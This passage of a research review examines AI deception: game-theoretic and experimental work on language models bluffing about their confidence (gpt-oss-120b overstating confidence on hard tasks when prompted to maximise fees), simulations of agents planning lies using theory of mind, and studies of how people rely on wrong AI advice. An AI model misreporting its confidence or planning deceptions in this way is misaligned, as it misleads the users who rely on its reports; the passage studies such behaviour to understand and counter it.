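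With a bias of b, each range must be 4b longer than the one below it, and N ranges fit only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. Messages therefore carry less information as interests diverge. A bias of 0.01 allows seven ranges, 0.04 allows four and 0.08 allows three. Once the bias reaches 0.25, there is only one range, and the app's message carries no information.

The driver allows for the maker's bias, so her estimates are right on average and the maker gains nothing from slanting them. The vagueness of the messages leaves both sides worse off. A maker that could bind itself to report ω exactly would do better than one that could only promise to, so even a self-interested company has a reason to want outside verification.

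Language models reveal more than this theory predicts. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave eight models the sender's role and collected almost 40,000 messages. The models typically stated the true value plus their bias. At a bias of 0.12, their messages conveyed an average of 82 per cent of the available information about ω, compared with 18 per cent in the most informative equilibrium. This average excludes one model that often broke the required format. People also tend to reveal more than predicted in laboratory versions of the game.

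A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the truth, but one who does not will be misled by the same amount every time. The result is also weaker evidence of honesty than it looks, because the receiver in the test was a statistical procedure fitted to each model's own messages, and vagueness would have lowered the sender's pay-off against it. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore say that their results do not show what the models would do when vagueness raises the sender's pay-off.

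### The Confidence Game

Many systems can state how confident they are in an answer, and designers often display this figure to help users decide when to rely on the answer. Suppose a coding agent earns a fee whenever a software engineer hands it a task, whether the task is easy or hard. In cheap-talk theory, its confidence reports should therefore be uninformative. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) make some agents honest and let the user remember what happened last time, which can make the reports informative.

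The game has two players, a user and an agent, and lasts two rounds. Each round runs as follows:

1. The agent learns whether the task is easy or hard for it, and so how likely it is to succeed. The user does not know this.
2. The agent reports high or low confidence.
3. The user either delegates the task for a fee c or does it herself at a cost in effort e, which is larger than c. She always succeeds, but the agent may fail. A completed task is worth r to her.
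4. If she delegated, she sees whether the agent succeeded. If she did not, she learns nothing about how it would have done.
5. She revises her opinion of the agent and carries it into the next round.

She does not know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or how able it is. An honest agent always reports its true chance of success, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most in fees. A more able agent finds more of the tasks easy.

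A single report can raise a person's opinion of an agent's honesty and lower her opinion of its ability. If she expects strategic agents always to report high confidence, a report of low confidence proves to her that the agent is honest, but it also suggests that the agent is less able.

### When delegation pays

Let p be the chance that the agent succeeds, given its report. Delegating is worth rp − c to the user on average, and doing the task herself is worth r − e. She should delegate if

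rp − c ≥ r − e, or p ≥ 1 − (e − c)/r

The threshold falls as the agent saves her more effort relative to the task's value. With r = 10, e = 4 and c = 1, the threshold is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. At that chance of success, she expects 7 − 1 = 6 points from delegating and gets 10 − 4 = 6 from doing the work herself.

Suppose the agent succeeds on 90 per cent of easy tasks and 30 per cent of hard ones, and 60 per cent of tasks are easy. Delegating an easy task yields 9 − 1 = 8 points, 2 more than she gets by doing it herself. Delegating a hard one yields 3 − 1 = 2 points, 4 fewer than she gets by doing it herself. To break even, she must therefore delegate at least two easy tasks for every hard one.

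Suppose every strategic agent reports high confidence on everything, and she thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that her agent is honest. Out of 100 tasks, the 60 easy ones all get high reports. Of the 40 hard ones, 10 get an honest low report and 30 get a bluff. The 90 high reports then cover two easy tasks for every hard one, and the agent succeeds on 63 of the 90, or 70 per cent. Delegating on a high report is worthwhile only if she thinks the agent is at least 25 per cent likely to be honest.

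The general condition compares the odds that a high report comes from an easy task with the odds she needs. If θ is the share of easy tasks and h is her belief that the agent is honest, she should delegate on a high report when

θ / [(1 − θ)(1 − h)] ≥ 2

where the 2 comes from the gains and losses in this example. Arghal and colleagues call the left-hand side the trust index. It makes ability and honesty partly interchangeable:

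| Share of tasks the user expects to be easy | Lowest belief in honesty at which a high report justifies delegation |
|---|---|
| 40% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 25% |
| 67% or more | None needed |

The last row describes an agent so able that the user gains by delegating even if it always bluffs. That does not make it trustworthy, because she would gain more if she could learn from its reports which tasks to keep. An agent below the line cannot persuade her in the final round with any report, even a truthful high one.

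### Why honest reporting breaks down

Honest agents report truthfully by definition, but Arghal and colleagues prove that strategic agents will not do so in either round. Their proof for the first round assumes that the players do not end up in a final-round equilibrium when another would make both better off.

If strategic agents reported truthfully and the user knew it, she would take a report of high confidence to mean that the task was easy. If the agent then failed, she would attribute the failure to the one-in-ten chance of failing at an easy task and think no worse of the agent's honesty. A strategic agent with a hard task could therefore report high confidence, collect the fee and probably fail, without damaging its reputation.

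Telling the truth, on the other hand, would lose the agent fees. Suppose able agents find 80 per cent of tasks easy, less able ones find 40 per cent easy, and the user thinks the two types equally likely. She also gives the agent a 40 per cent chance of being honest. After a high report that she believed, she would expect 67 per cent of its future tasks to be easy and would be willing to delegate again. After a low report, she would expect only 50 per cent to be easy. She would then need to be at least 50 per cent confident of the agent's honesty to delegate again, and she is less confident than that. The agent would therefore lose both this round's fee and the next one's by admitting that the task is hard.

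When all agents are honest, their reports are trusted, which makes it safe for one to bluff. Universal honesty therefore cannot last once agents respond to that opportunity. In the last round, a strategic agent no longer has a reputation to protect, so it reports high confidence whenever that wins the fee.

### When agents overstate or understate their confidence

How often a strategic agent bluffs in the first round depends on how secure its reputation is and how much it values the present fee over the next one. An example is a user who delegates only on high reports, with the same numbers as above.

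If she is at least 78 per cent confident that the agent is honest, she would still delegate on the next high report after a failed task. At exactly 78 per cent, a failure would lower her confidence to about 38 per cent, which is just enough for her to delegate. The agent therefore bluffs on every hard task, however heavily it weights future payoffs.

When the user's trust is between 25 and 78 per cent, one failure ends the relationship. This gives the agent a reason not to bluff, since a low report would mark it as honest and secure the next fee. A bluff earns the present fee but, with probability 0.7, loses the next. Bluffing on every hard task is therefore worthwhile only if the agent gives the present round more than about 41 per cent of the total weight. A more patient agent bluffs on some hard tasks and admits that others are hard. It can't stop bluffing altogether, because the user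 would then put failures down to bad luck again and bluffing would become safe. With other numbers, a third case arises in which the user's trust is so low that even a success does not preserve it. The agent then bluffs on every hard task only if it values the present fee more than the next.

A strategic agent can mislead users more easily when it has a reputation for honesty, so a campaign that raised users' trust without changing the agents could increase bluffing.

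An agent may also have a reason to report low confidence. The user sees outcomes only when she delegates, so an agent that expects to fail can hide the evidence by getting her to turn it down. A low report is accurate when the task is hard, but on an easy task it understates the agent's confidence and discourages a user who should delegate. Understating benefits the agent only if she treats a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one.

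Arghal and colleagues prove that, in equilibrium, strategic agents understate their confidence on easy tasks only if they also bluff on some hard ones and the user puts the chance that an agent is honest below 50 per cent. Suppose 60 of 100 tasks are easy and 20 per cent of agents are honest, while the strategic agents report low confidence on every easy task and high confidence on three-quarters of the hard ones. Then 36 tasks bring high reports, of which only 12 are easy, and 64 bring low reports, of which 48 are easy, so the user would do better to delegate on a low report. If most agents were honest, their truthful reports would keep high confidence a sign of an easy task.

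### A language model in the agent's place

To see how a real system would play, Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025. They told it the true chance of success on each task, 85 per cent if the task was easy and 15 per cent if it was hard, and asked it to report one of those two figures. Any false report was therefore a choice of signal rather than a misjudgement of the model's own ability. They collected almost 4,000 reports across 100 situations, which varied in the user's beliefs about the agent and the weight on the present round.

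The model claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of hard tasks, which, according to its instructions, it would probably fail. It almost never understated its confidence, reporting high confidence on 98 per cent of easy tasks. When the present fee carried the most weight, the model bluffed on 72 per cent of hard tasks, whereas theory predicts that a trusted agent will bluff on all of them.

The model's restraint seems to have come from misjudging the user. When asked what pay-off it expected from each report, it gave different figures for the two in some cases, and in those it chose the report with the higher stated pay-off 95 per cent of the time. But in situations where the user was certain to delegate after a high report, it put the chance of delegation at 68 per cent on average. It also expected a failure to damage its reputation when that reputation was secure. A model that understood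 the user better might therefore bluff more.

These figures come from a model whose instructions invited bluffing. The prompt told it to maximise its fees, described it as strategic, and explained that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth. The experiment cannot show how often a model would bluff without such instructions, or whether ordinary commercial training would produce the same motive.

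The bluffing rate also depends on the prompt's wording. Across the five versions that the researchers compared, it ranged from 56 per cent, the headline figure, to 86 per cent. On a matched set of situations, asking the model to state how it expected the user to respond reduced bluffing by about 21 percentage points.

A second test used real mathematics questions, and the model had to estimate its own chance of being right. It answered each question once outside the game and once as part of it.

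| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82% | 86% |
| Answers that were right | 73% | 67% |
| Gap in confidence between right and wrong answers | 29 points | 14 points |
| Right when stated confidence was 90% or more | 87% | 74% |

The model's calibration was already imperfect and became worse in the game. The third row matters most to a user deciding what to delegate, because the confidence figure became much less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The first two rows are harder to interpret because most of the extra overconfidence came from a fall in accuracy that the researchers could not explain, and the rest came from higher confidence.

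### How much of the loss a wary user can avoid

Arghal and colleagues then calculated how much a user would lose because of the bluffing in the first experiment. They defined the gains from delegation as how much better off a user would be with an honest agent than with no agent. A user who believed the agent's reports would lose 68 per cent of those gains. A user who knew exactly how often the agent bluffed and responded as well as possible would still suffer 71 per cent of that loss.

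The earlier example shows why knowing that some agents bluff is of limited help. With an honest agent, the user gains 2 points on each of 60 easy tasks, or 120 points per 100 tasks. If half of agents are honest and the rest always bluff, she also delegates 20 hard tasks and loses 4 points on each, leaving her with 40. Knowing about the bluffing does not recover the lost 80 points, because she cannot tell the 20 bluffs from the 60 true reports, and delegating all 80 tasks is still her best choice.

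If only 10 per cent of agents are honest, there are 36 bluffs, and a credulous user ends up 24 points worse off than if she had no agent. A wary user avoids that loss by refusing to delegate, but she also misses the 120 points that honest reports would have brought her.

Warning people about deceptive machines therefore protects them mainly when dishonesty is common. In the researchers' calculation, the share of the loss that users cannot avoid rises from 59 per cent when they think honesty unlikely to 95 per cent when they think it very likely. Only more truthful reports can recover that share.

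A user can also be too wary. If every agent were strategic but more than 73 per cent of them were able, the credulous user would do better on average than one who understood the bluffing but underestimated the agents' ability. To calibrate her trust, a user needs to judge both the agents' honesty and their ability.

No people took part in this calculation, and its result depends on several assumptions. The researchers measured the model's behaviour only in the first round and assumed that strategic agents would always bluff in the second, where about two-thirds of the credulous user's loss occurs. They also assumed that less able agents would make the same reports as the model did when it played an able agent. When the model played a less able agent in 20 of the situations, it bluffed about 11 percentage points less often, so this assumption somewhat overstates the loss.

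### What the two-round game leaves out

The second round stands in for the agent's whole future, a common simplification in economic models of reputation. In a longer relationship an agent has more fees to lose, and Sobel's theory of credibility explains how the value of a reputation can sustain good behaviour without a binding contract. The theory also predicts that a trusted agent will wait to betray the user until the stakes are high, which a game with two rounds of equal value to the user can't represent.

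Payment per delegation matters just as much. A company that charges a flat subscription earns nothing extra from each task it wins, though it may still want users to feel that the product is capable. Payment only for success would not be enough to stop the bluffing, because on a hard task in the worked example the agent would still collect the fee 30 per cent of the time. In a final round, a penalty for failure of more than about 43 per cent of the fee would make bluffing on hard tasks unprofitable, provided that it was small enough for the agent still to want the easy ones. In the game, however, the user's only sanction is to stop delegating.

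The user in the game revises her beliefs with perfect accuracy, unlike a real user, but she has fewer ways to protect herself. She considers only the present round, never delegates a task just to test the agent, and cannot inspect the agent's work before relying on it. Doula, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making*, propose a different model in which the user can accept a recommendation or spend resources to verify it. Such checks would catch some bluffs before they did harm, especially if the agent could not predict when it would be checked.

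Finally, the game has only one user and one agent whose honesty never changes. In a market, developers can copy whichever reporting methods earn the most, and honest agents may lose customers to those that bluff. Modeling a population whose members imitate one another usually requires simulation.

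## Simulations of societies with deceiving agents

An agent-based simulation is a computer program with many simple decision-makers (agents), each with rules for how to act and when to change its behaviour. A researcher sets the rules and starting conditions, runs the program for many rounds, and records what the agents end up doing. The method suits questions too complex for the equations of a two-player game, such as whether dishonest navigation apps would replace honest ones if developers kept copying whichever app earned the most.

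A simulation can show that an outcome follows from its rules, but not that it happens in the world, where the rules may differ. If developers in a simulated market copy one another, and one dishonest app ruins the market for the honest ones, that refutes the claim that an honest majority is always safe. A regulator would still need evidence that real developers copy one another in the same way.

### A dealer who models the buyer's mind

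Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated a single conversation. Their example is a car dealer who knows that a car is unsafe and a buyer who will want it if she thinks it is safe. When she asks about safety, the dealer goes through four steps:

1. He imagines giving each possible answer, adds it to his list of what the buyer already believes, and works out what she would conclude.
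2. He picks the answer that would lead her to buy, which here is the lie that the car is safe.
3. He estimates the lie's chance of success by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: the buyer's trust in him, his communicative skill, and his confidence in his picture of her mind.
4. He lies if the result reaches his threshold, which is 0.25 for a reckless dealer and 0.75 for a cautious one. Otherwise he tells the truth.

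The buyer has a threshold too. A credulous buyer believes the dealer if her trust is at least 0.25, and a sceptical one if it is at least 0.75. Below her threshold, she believes the opposite of what he tells her.

In one run, trust was 0.4 and both skill and confidence were 0.8. The estimate was 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.26, and the cautious dealer admitted that the car was unsafe. The sceptical buyer took this for a lie and concluded that the car was safe, as the dealer had wanted. In another run, trust was 0.8, which raised the estimate to 0.51. A reckless dealer lied, and the sceptical buyer believed him.

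Sarkadi and colleagues call the first result "unintended deception" and conclude that scepticism can harm the sceptic. The name fits badly with their definition of deception, which requires an intention to deceive. The result depends on treating distrust of a statement as belief in its opposite. A real buyer who distrusted the dealer could leave the question open or hire a mechanic, and she might notice that a dealer who admits a fault is speaking against his own interest.

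The researchers chose the three numbers themselves and did not model where they come from. The program therefore shows how a machine could plan a deception step by step, but its figure of 0.26 does not predict how often such a lie would work.

### How deception spreads

To study whole populations, *The evolution of deception* (Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) models only the costs and benefits of the agents' reasoning, not the reasoning itself. It treats knowledge, such as the traffic reports that drivers share, as a public good, which everyone can use whether or not they helped to provide it.

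In their game, five agents from a population of 100 can each put 1 point into a pot. The program triples the pot and divides it equally among the five. If all five contribute, each gets back 3 points, a gain of 2. An agent that withholds its point while the others contribute gains 2.4, so it does better by withholding, but if everyone withholds, nobody gains anything. Agents can also stay out of the game and receive a guaranteed 0.3 points. Over time, they copy strategies that earn more than their own and occasionally try one at random.

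Some agents contribute and also punish defectors, who openly withhold contributions. Peer-punishers pay to fine defectors one by one, while pool-punishers pay in advance into a fund for punishment. Deceivers withhold contributions but appear to contribute, so they escape both kinds of punishment. Only interrogators, who pay to question other agents, can catch and fine deceivers.

The cost of deceiving rises with the number of agents to convince and falls with the deceiver's skill and the general level of trust. Trust in this model is the share of agents who are not openly defecting. If nobody defects openly, trust is complete and deceiving costs nothing unless interrogators are present.

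Sarkadi and colleagues ran six versions of the game. Each simulation began with only defectors and lasted 100,000 rounds, and they averaged the results of 1,000 simulations. In the table, contributors include those who also punish or interrogate, free-riders are defectors and deceivers together, and the remaining agents did not take part in the game.

| Version of the game | Contributors, strong imitation | Free-riders, strong imitation | Contributors, weaker imitation |
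|---|---|---|---|
| No deceivers; both kinds of punisher | Over 99% | Under 1% | Over 99% |
| Deceivers added | 20% | 62% | 19% |
| Deceivers, pool-punishers and interrogators | 19% | 59% | 19% |
| Deceivers, peer-punishers and interrogators | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Deceivers and centralised regulators, who interrogate and pool-punish | 13% | 60% | 14% |
| Deceivers and decentralised regulators, who interrogate and peer-punish | 77% | 16% | 28% |

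Adding deceivers ended the near-total cooperation of the first game. Deceivers made up 29 per cent of the population, and open defectors rose from almost none to 32 per cent. Defectors probably spread because deceivers earned more than the peer-punishers, which left fewer punishers to deter defection. If so, undetected deception also weakens the defences against ordinary cheating.

Separate interrogators did not help much. Cooperation recovered only when the same agents both fined defectors and interrogated suspects, case by case, and when agents always copied the better strategy. Deceivers then fell to 6 per cent.

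### Why the recovery is fragile

Decentralised regulators have an advantage partly because of how the model sets the cost of regulation. Centralised regulators pay into the punishment fund even when nobody misbehaves, while decentralised ones pay for each offender they fine, so they pay less when offenders are rare. A real central agency might be cheaper because it can use the same staff and software to investigate many complaints.

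The recovery also nearly disappears when agents imitate slightly less strictly. The "weaker" setting is 1,000 on a scale that starts at zero. Under the usual formula for imitation, agents at that setting almost always copy a strategy that earns as little as 0.01 points more than their own.

Such a small change probably matters because the pay-offs are nearly tied. Suppose that everyone is a decentralised regulator until one agent stops regulating and only contributes. That agent pays a tax of 0.5 towards policing, while each regulator pays 0.5 to interrogate it. With strict imitation, the regulators' tiny share of the tax is enough to keep their pay-off higher. With slightly looser imitation, the choice between the two strategies is nearly random, so a second agent may well stop regulating too. Each regulator then has two agents to interrogate, contributors do better than regulators, and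 the population loses its protection against deceivers. The researchers also found that a higher tax favoured the regulators, which is consistent with this explanation.

Even decentralised regulation failed when deceivers had the highest possible skill, because the formulas reduce both the cost of deceiving and the risk of being caught to zero at that level.

### The tragedy of the digital commons

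The tragedy of the commons is the ruin of a shared resource, such as a pasture, when each user gains by taking more than it can sustain. In 2004, the philosophers Gian Maria Greco and Luciano Floridi extended the idea to digital information, which people can exploit and pollute. Sarkadi and colleagues apply it to deception. Everyone benefits from accurate shared knowledge, but each agent can gain by using it while adding falsehoods. They argue that machines able to deceive and to learn from others will come to do this because they gain from it, and that people and machines will then stop contributing to shared knowledge.

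The proposed remedy is to let members of a community investigate one another and penalise those who mislead. One example is Silk Road, an illegal online market where buyers could check sellers' past claims in public forums and earned rewards for exposing bad vendors. It shows that such a system can exist, but also that it can serve a harmful purpose, since reliable reviews helped Silk Road become the leading site for buying drugs.

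The simulation captures only part of this argument. A deceiver in the game adds nothing to the pot, whereas a false traffic report is worse than no report because drivers act on it. False information of that kind would presumably do more damage than the model accounts for. The simulated agents also have no beliefs, true or false, so the program would run identically if "deceiver" meant a tax evader.

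A natural response to polluted information is to add machines that always tell the truth. Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026), in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, tested it in a simpler game with 900 agents. Deceivers exploit truth-tellers, investigators expose deceivers, and truth-tellers do better than investigators because they save the cost of checking. With the settings used in the main experiments, each agent's advantage over the one it meets is:

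| | Meets a deceiver | Meets a truth-teller | Meets an investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver | 0 | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| Truth-teller | −0.10 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Investigator | +0.15 | −0.25 | 0 |

As in rock, paper, scissors, each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the third, so the population cycles among them. Song and colleagues fixed some agents permanently in one role, as a company might release truthful or fact-checking bots. On a grid where each agent deals with four neighbours, making 13 per cent of agents permanent truth-tellers raised deception among the rest to a peak of 85 per cent, because the truth-tellers were easy victims. Making 29 per cent permanent investigators raised truth-telling among the rest to a peak of 66 per cent. In networks where a few agents have very many contacts, deception peaked at 89 per cent with only 2 per cent permanent truth-tellers, and truth-telling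 peaked at 74 per cent with only 1 per cent permanent investigators.

The investigators in this model never make mistakes, which makes them look more effective than they would be in practice. Its result on penalties needs even more caution. Song and colleagues report that a penalty for exposed deceivers did not stabilise truth-telling, but their formula multiplies the deceiver's loss by one minus the penalty. With the settings above, a penalty of 0.8 therefore *reduces* the loss from 0.15 to 0.03. The simulation applied this rule correctly, but its result is not evidence about the effect of real fines.

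Other assumptions matter as much. Song and colleagues report earlier work in which deception was stable only if agents cared about doing better than others, rather than only about their own pay-offs. In *Costly hide and seek pays* (2014), which used different rules, better detection of cheats did not necessarily favour cooperation.

### An arms race in theory of mind

Investigators may have to reason about deceivers who reason about them. An agent at the first level of theory of mind thinks about what another agent believes. At the second level, it also considers what the other agent thinks it believes. For example, if the dealer knows that the buyer expects him to lie, he might tell the truth in order to be disbelieved.

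Sarkadi's *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) simulated an evolving population of deceivers and investigators with different levels of theory of mind. Investigators had to be one level above deceivers to dominate them, which gave deceivers a reason to move up too. If this holds outside the simulation, a detector built for today's deceptive systems will need continual improvement.

Other models suggest that deeper reasoning can backfire. Alon's *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) found that agents with too much theory of mind saw intentions in random or harmless behaviour and hurt themselves by reacting to it. *Theory of mind: Did evolution fool us?* likewise found that cooperation favours lower levels of sophistication.

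An agent may also be able to defend itself without thinking further ahead than the deceiver. The agent in *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) watches for signs that its predictions about another agent are failing. As Alon describes it, the agent then stops trying to work out what the other is thinking and switches to a policy fixed in advance, such as refusing all further cooperation. The threat of this switch deters more sophisticated agents from manipulating it. Similarly, a driver could delete an app whose errors looked suspicious, without knowing how it misled her. But the threat works only on a deceiver that wants to keep her as a customer, and Song and colleagues think that one willing to accept a loss in order to do harm probably cannot be deterred.

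### DAMAS, a proposed common framework

None of these models gives agents both beliefs, which the dealer has, and a society, which the populations have. Sarkadi argues that most AI research on deception is similarly fragmented. Logicians distinguish lying from deceiving precisely but leave out degrees of trust. Models of strategy show which deceptions benefit the deceiver but do not represent how beliefs change, and experiments with robots use machines that can barely reason or converse.

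Sarkadi also argues that deception has received too little attention. In a database search of AI publications from 2000 to 2022, 1,480 mentioned deception in the title or abstract and 10,493 mentioned trust, about seven times as many. The search was run on 13 January 2022, so it covers almost none of that year and predates most research on deception by language models. Word counts are also a rough measure, since a paper on fraud or fake news may never use the word "deception", and "trust region" is a mathematical term unrelated to trusting anyone. The figures support the claim of neglect better than the claim of fragmentation, which rests on Sarkadi's reading of the literature.

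The proposed remedy is DAMAS, a framework for building and explaining simulations of deception. It would have three layers, which Sarkadi takes from JaCaMo, an existing platform for programming multi-agent systems. In the case of the navigation app, they might contain the following:

- The agent layer would hold the beliefs, goals and reasoning of the driver, the app and its maker.
- The environment layer would hold the roads, the traffic and the data that reach the app.
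- The organisation layer would hold the maker's contract with the petrol stations and the rules that a regulator enforces.

Sarkadi sets three design principles for the framework. It should be expressive enough to answer counterfactual questions, such as whether the app would still choose the detour if the payments stopped. It should be scalable and modular, so that researchers can add a new kind of deceiver without rebuilding the rest. It should also be usable by people who are not AI experts, especially intelligence analysts, who would compare several stories about a case and choose the one that best explains the evidence.

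Combining the layers makes sense, because someone who studies only the app's messages may miss the payments behind a misleading route. But each layer adds quantities that must be estimated. The dealer model already relied on three assumed numbers, and a framework with hundreds could produce a plausible explanation for almost any case. Sarkadi's hope that DAMAS would free analysis from bias is therefore optimistic. An explanation drawn from a simulation applies to the real case only if the two work alike.

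Sarkadi described DAMAS as still to be developed. Some components already existed, since the dealer and buyer run in Jason, the programming language of JaCaMo's agent layer. Two 2026 studies that Sarkadi co-wrote, one on networks and one on detecting failed predictions, still model separate aspects of deception. The network study does not cite DAMAS, and its agents have no beliefs or institutions.

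### Whether the models fit today's machines

Jason agents store their beliefs and goals as explicit statements, so an engineer can open the dealer's memory and find the belief that the car is unsafe. A language model produces text from billions of numerical settings and has no such list of statements, so anyone who describes it in terms of beliefs must infer them from what it writes or does.

Some evidence suggests that agents' descriptions of their own decisions can still be useful. *Evolving Deception* (2026) classified the decisions that language-model agents recorded in their reflections while competing to win. Agents based on Google's Gemini explicitly chose deception in 80 per cent of turns, and those based on Alibaba's Qwen did so in 60 per cent, so their falsehoods were unlikely to be mere errors. But the reflections do not establish that the stated plan caused the action, because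 a model can write a plausible reason for something it would have done anyway.

The Confidence Game gives a more direct link, because the language model's choices there usually followed the expected pay-offs it reported. But the model also misjudged the user, so a simulation of such a machine could not assume that it reasons as neatly as the dealer.

Researchers can also simulate agents without writing deception into the rules. Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Deception and Skepticism via Theory of Mind*, gave a simulated buyer and seller theory of mind and only the aim of maximising reward. The buyer learned to disguise its preferences, and the seller learned to discount the buyer's signals. This is closer to how a commercial system might become deceptive, since its developers would train it to maximise a reward without explicitly giving it the option to deceive.

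### What a simulation would have to predict

A simulation becomes testable when it rules out some result that an experiment could produce. In evolutionary biology, *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) paired a mathematical model with a comparison of primate species. Sarkadi and colleagues suggest fitting their model to data on how often people lie, which show that a few people tell most of the lies. Fitting alone would be a weak test, because a model with many adjustable parameters can match data for the wrong reasons. A stronger test would be to fit the model to one community and then predict the level of deception in another.

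A laboratory could test the network model's prediction fairly soon. If people played the game for money alongside bots, adding always-truthful bots should increase lying among the people, and adding investigating bots should reduce it. Song and colleagues call for such experiments. If truthful bots instead made people more honest, perhaps by setting an example, the model would be missing something important about people.

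Researchers could test the dealer model by measuring what buyers do with an answer they distrust. The model predicts that buyers will believe the opposite, so it would fail if most of them suspended judgement.

The test for DAMAS would be harder because the framework is meant to explain individual cases. Researchers could take old fraud investigations in which the truth later came out, give the early evidence to two groups of analysts, and let only one group use DAMAS. The framework would pass if that group identified the deceivers more often without also accusing more honest people.

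## Experiments on how far people rely on misleading AI

In a simulation, a programmer sets how much a buyer trusts a dealer, so researchers need experiments to learn how real people respond to doubtful advice. In most of these experiments, participants answer questions with known answers, see or hear an AI's recommendation, and decide whether to follow it. The researchers ensure that some of the advice is wrong by choosing questions the AI gets wrong or by instructing it to argue for a false answer.

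### Measuring trust, reliance and accuracy

By planting errors in an AI's advice, researchers can count how often people follow bad advice and how often they reject good advice. Participants' accuracy alone can't separate these two errors. If an AI answers six of ten questions correctly, a participant who copies every answer scores 60 per cent. A participant who follows only four of the six right answers but corrects two of the four wrong ones also scores 60 per cent, despite being much better protected against a misleading AI.

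These counts measure reliance. To measure trust, researchers usually ask for ratings on a numbered scale. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) used a questionnaire that separates moral trust (for example, whether the AI is truthful, has integrity and has goodwill) from performance trust (whether it is capable, dependable, consistent and meticulous). Many experiments ask for only a single rating of "trust", which could reflect how people see the AI's honesty, goodwill or ability.

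Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* that researchers have often confused trust with reliance because the definitions are poorly understood. Bauhs and Cooke (1994), in one of the earliest studies of trust calibration, defined it as the relation between a user's reliance and a system's reliability. Their results show why the distinction between trust and reliance matters, since information about the system improved people's judgement of its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

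### Whether explanations and confidence figures help

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that tested explanations and confidence figures with university students, who were paid for each correct answer.

In one experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. They gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, and could change their own answer after each. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 but did not raise their accuracy, which was then 48.8 per cent.

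In each of the other two experiments, every group of 20 students got a different kind of help. One experiment used the visual puzzles and the other used verbal reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Everyone answered ten questions, and the AI was right on six of them. The table gives the main results. A participant "corrected" an error by rejecting the AI's answer and choosing the right one.

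| Task and help given | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy | Trust rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% | 3.95 |
| Puzzles: confidence figures | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% | 4.54 |
| LSAT: AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% | Not reported |
| LSAT: written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 4.45 |
| LSAT: explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% | 3.80 |
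| LSAT: confidence figures | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% | 4.00 |

On the puzzles, people with confidence figures corrected the AI's errors in 30 out of 80 chances, compared with 13 out of 80 for people with fluent explanations. These counts are small, and a test across all four groups that had AI help fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .055). The explanations and the confidence figures also came from different AI models, so some of the wrong answers may have been more tempting than others. People who left an error uncorrected did not necessarily believe it. Students without any AI help solved only 24.6 per cent of the puzzles, so some people may have doubted the AI's answer but been unable to find a better one.

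On the LSAT, the order of the groups was reversed, and this time the difference between them was statistically clear. People given written explanations did best, and they were the only group to beat the 60 per cent they could have scored by copying the AI. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people can check a verbal argument more easily against a verbal question than against a picture. The confidence figures were also less informative on the LSAT, because the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. Even with the best help, people missed more than half of the AI's errors.

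Explanations have had mixed results in other studies. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people who saw only an AI's prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Adding explanations made people follow the AI more often overall, but reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Mark Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong. It also cites work in which explanations helped by showing where the model's reasoning differed from the user's.

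*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's stated certainty was high, whereas the type of explanation made no difference. This influence is useful only if the model is well calibrated. In the Confidence Game, a model's stated confidence became a worse guide once the model had something to gain from being chosen.

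Explanations help most when users can check the steps, and confidence figures help most when someone has compared the model's past figures with its actual results. Without these checks, neither protects users from a deceptive system, because the same system produces the misleading answer, the explanation and the figure.

### Wrong answers in place of "I don't know"

People can also protect themselves by declining to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured how often they do so in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone was asked the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could decline any of them. Some participants could also see an answer from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that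 people rarely write about online, and the model got them wrong almost every time.

In three of the experiments, some participants also played for money. They gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. The table shows the share of questions that people declined.

| Study | Participants | No AI | AI available | No AI, playing for money | AI available, playing for money |
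|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI | 314 | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b: recorded AI answers | 310 | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2: confidence also measured | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminder of the payments with each question | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer shown without asking | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

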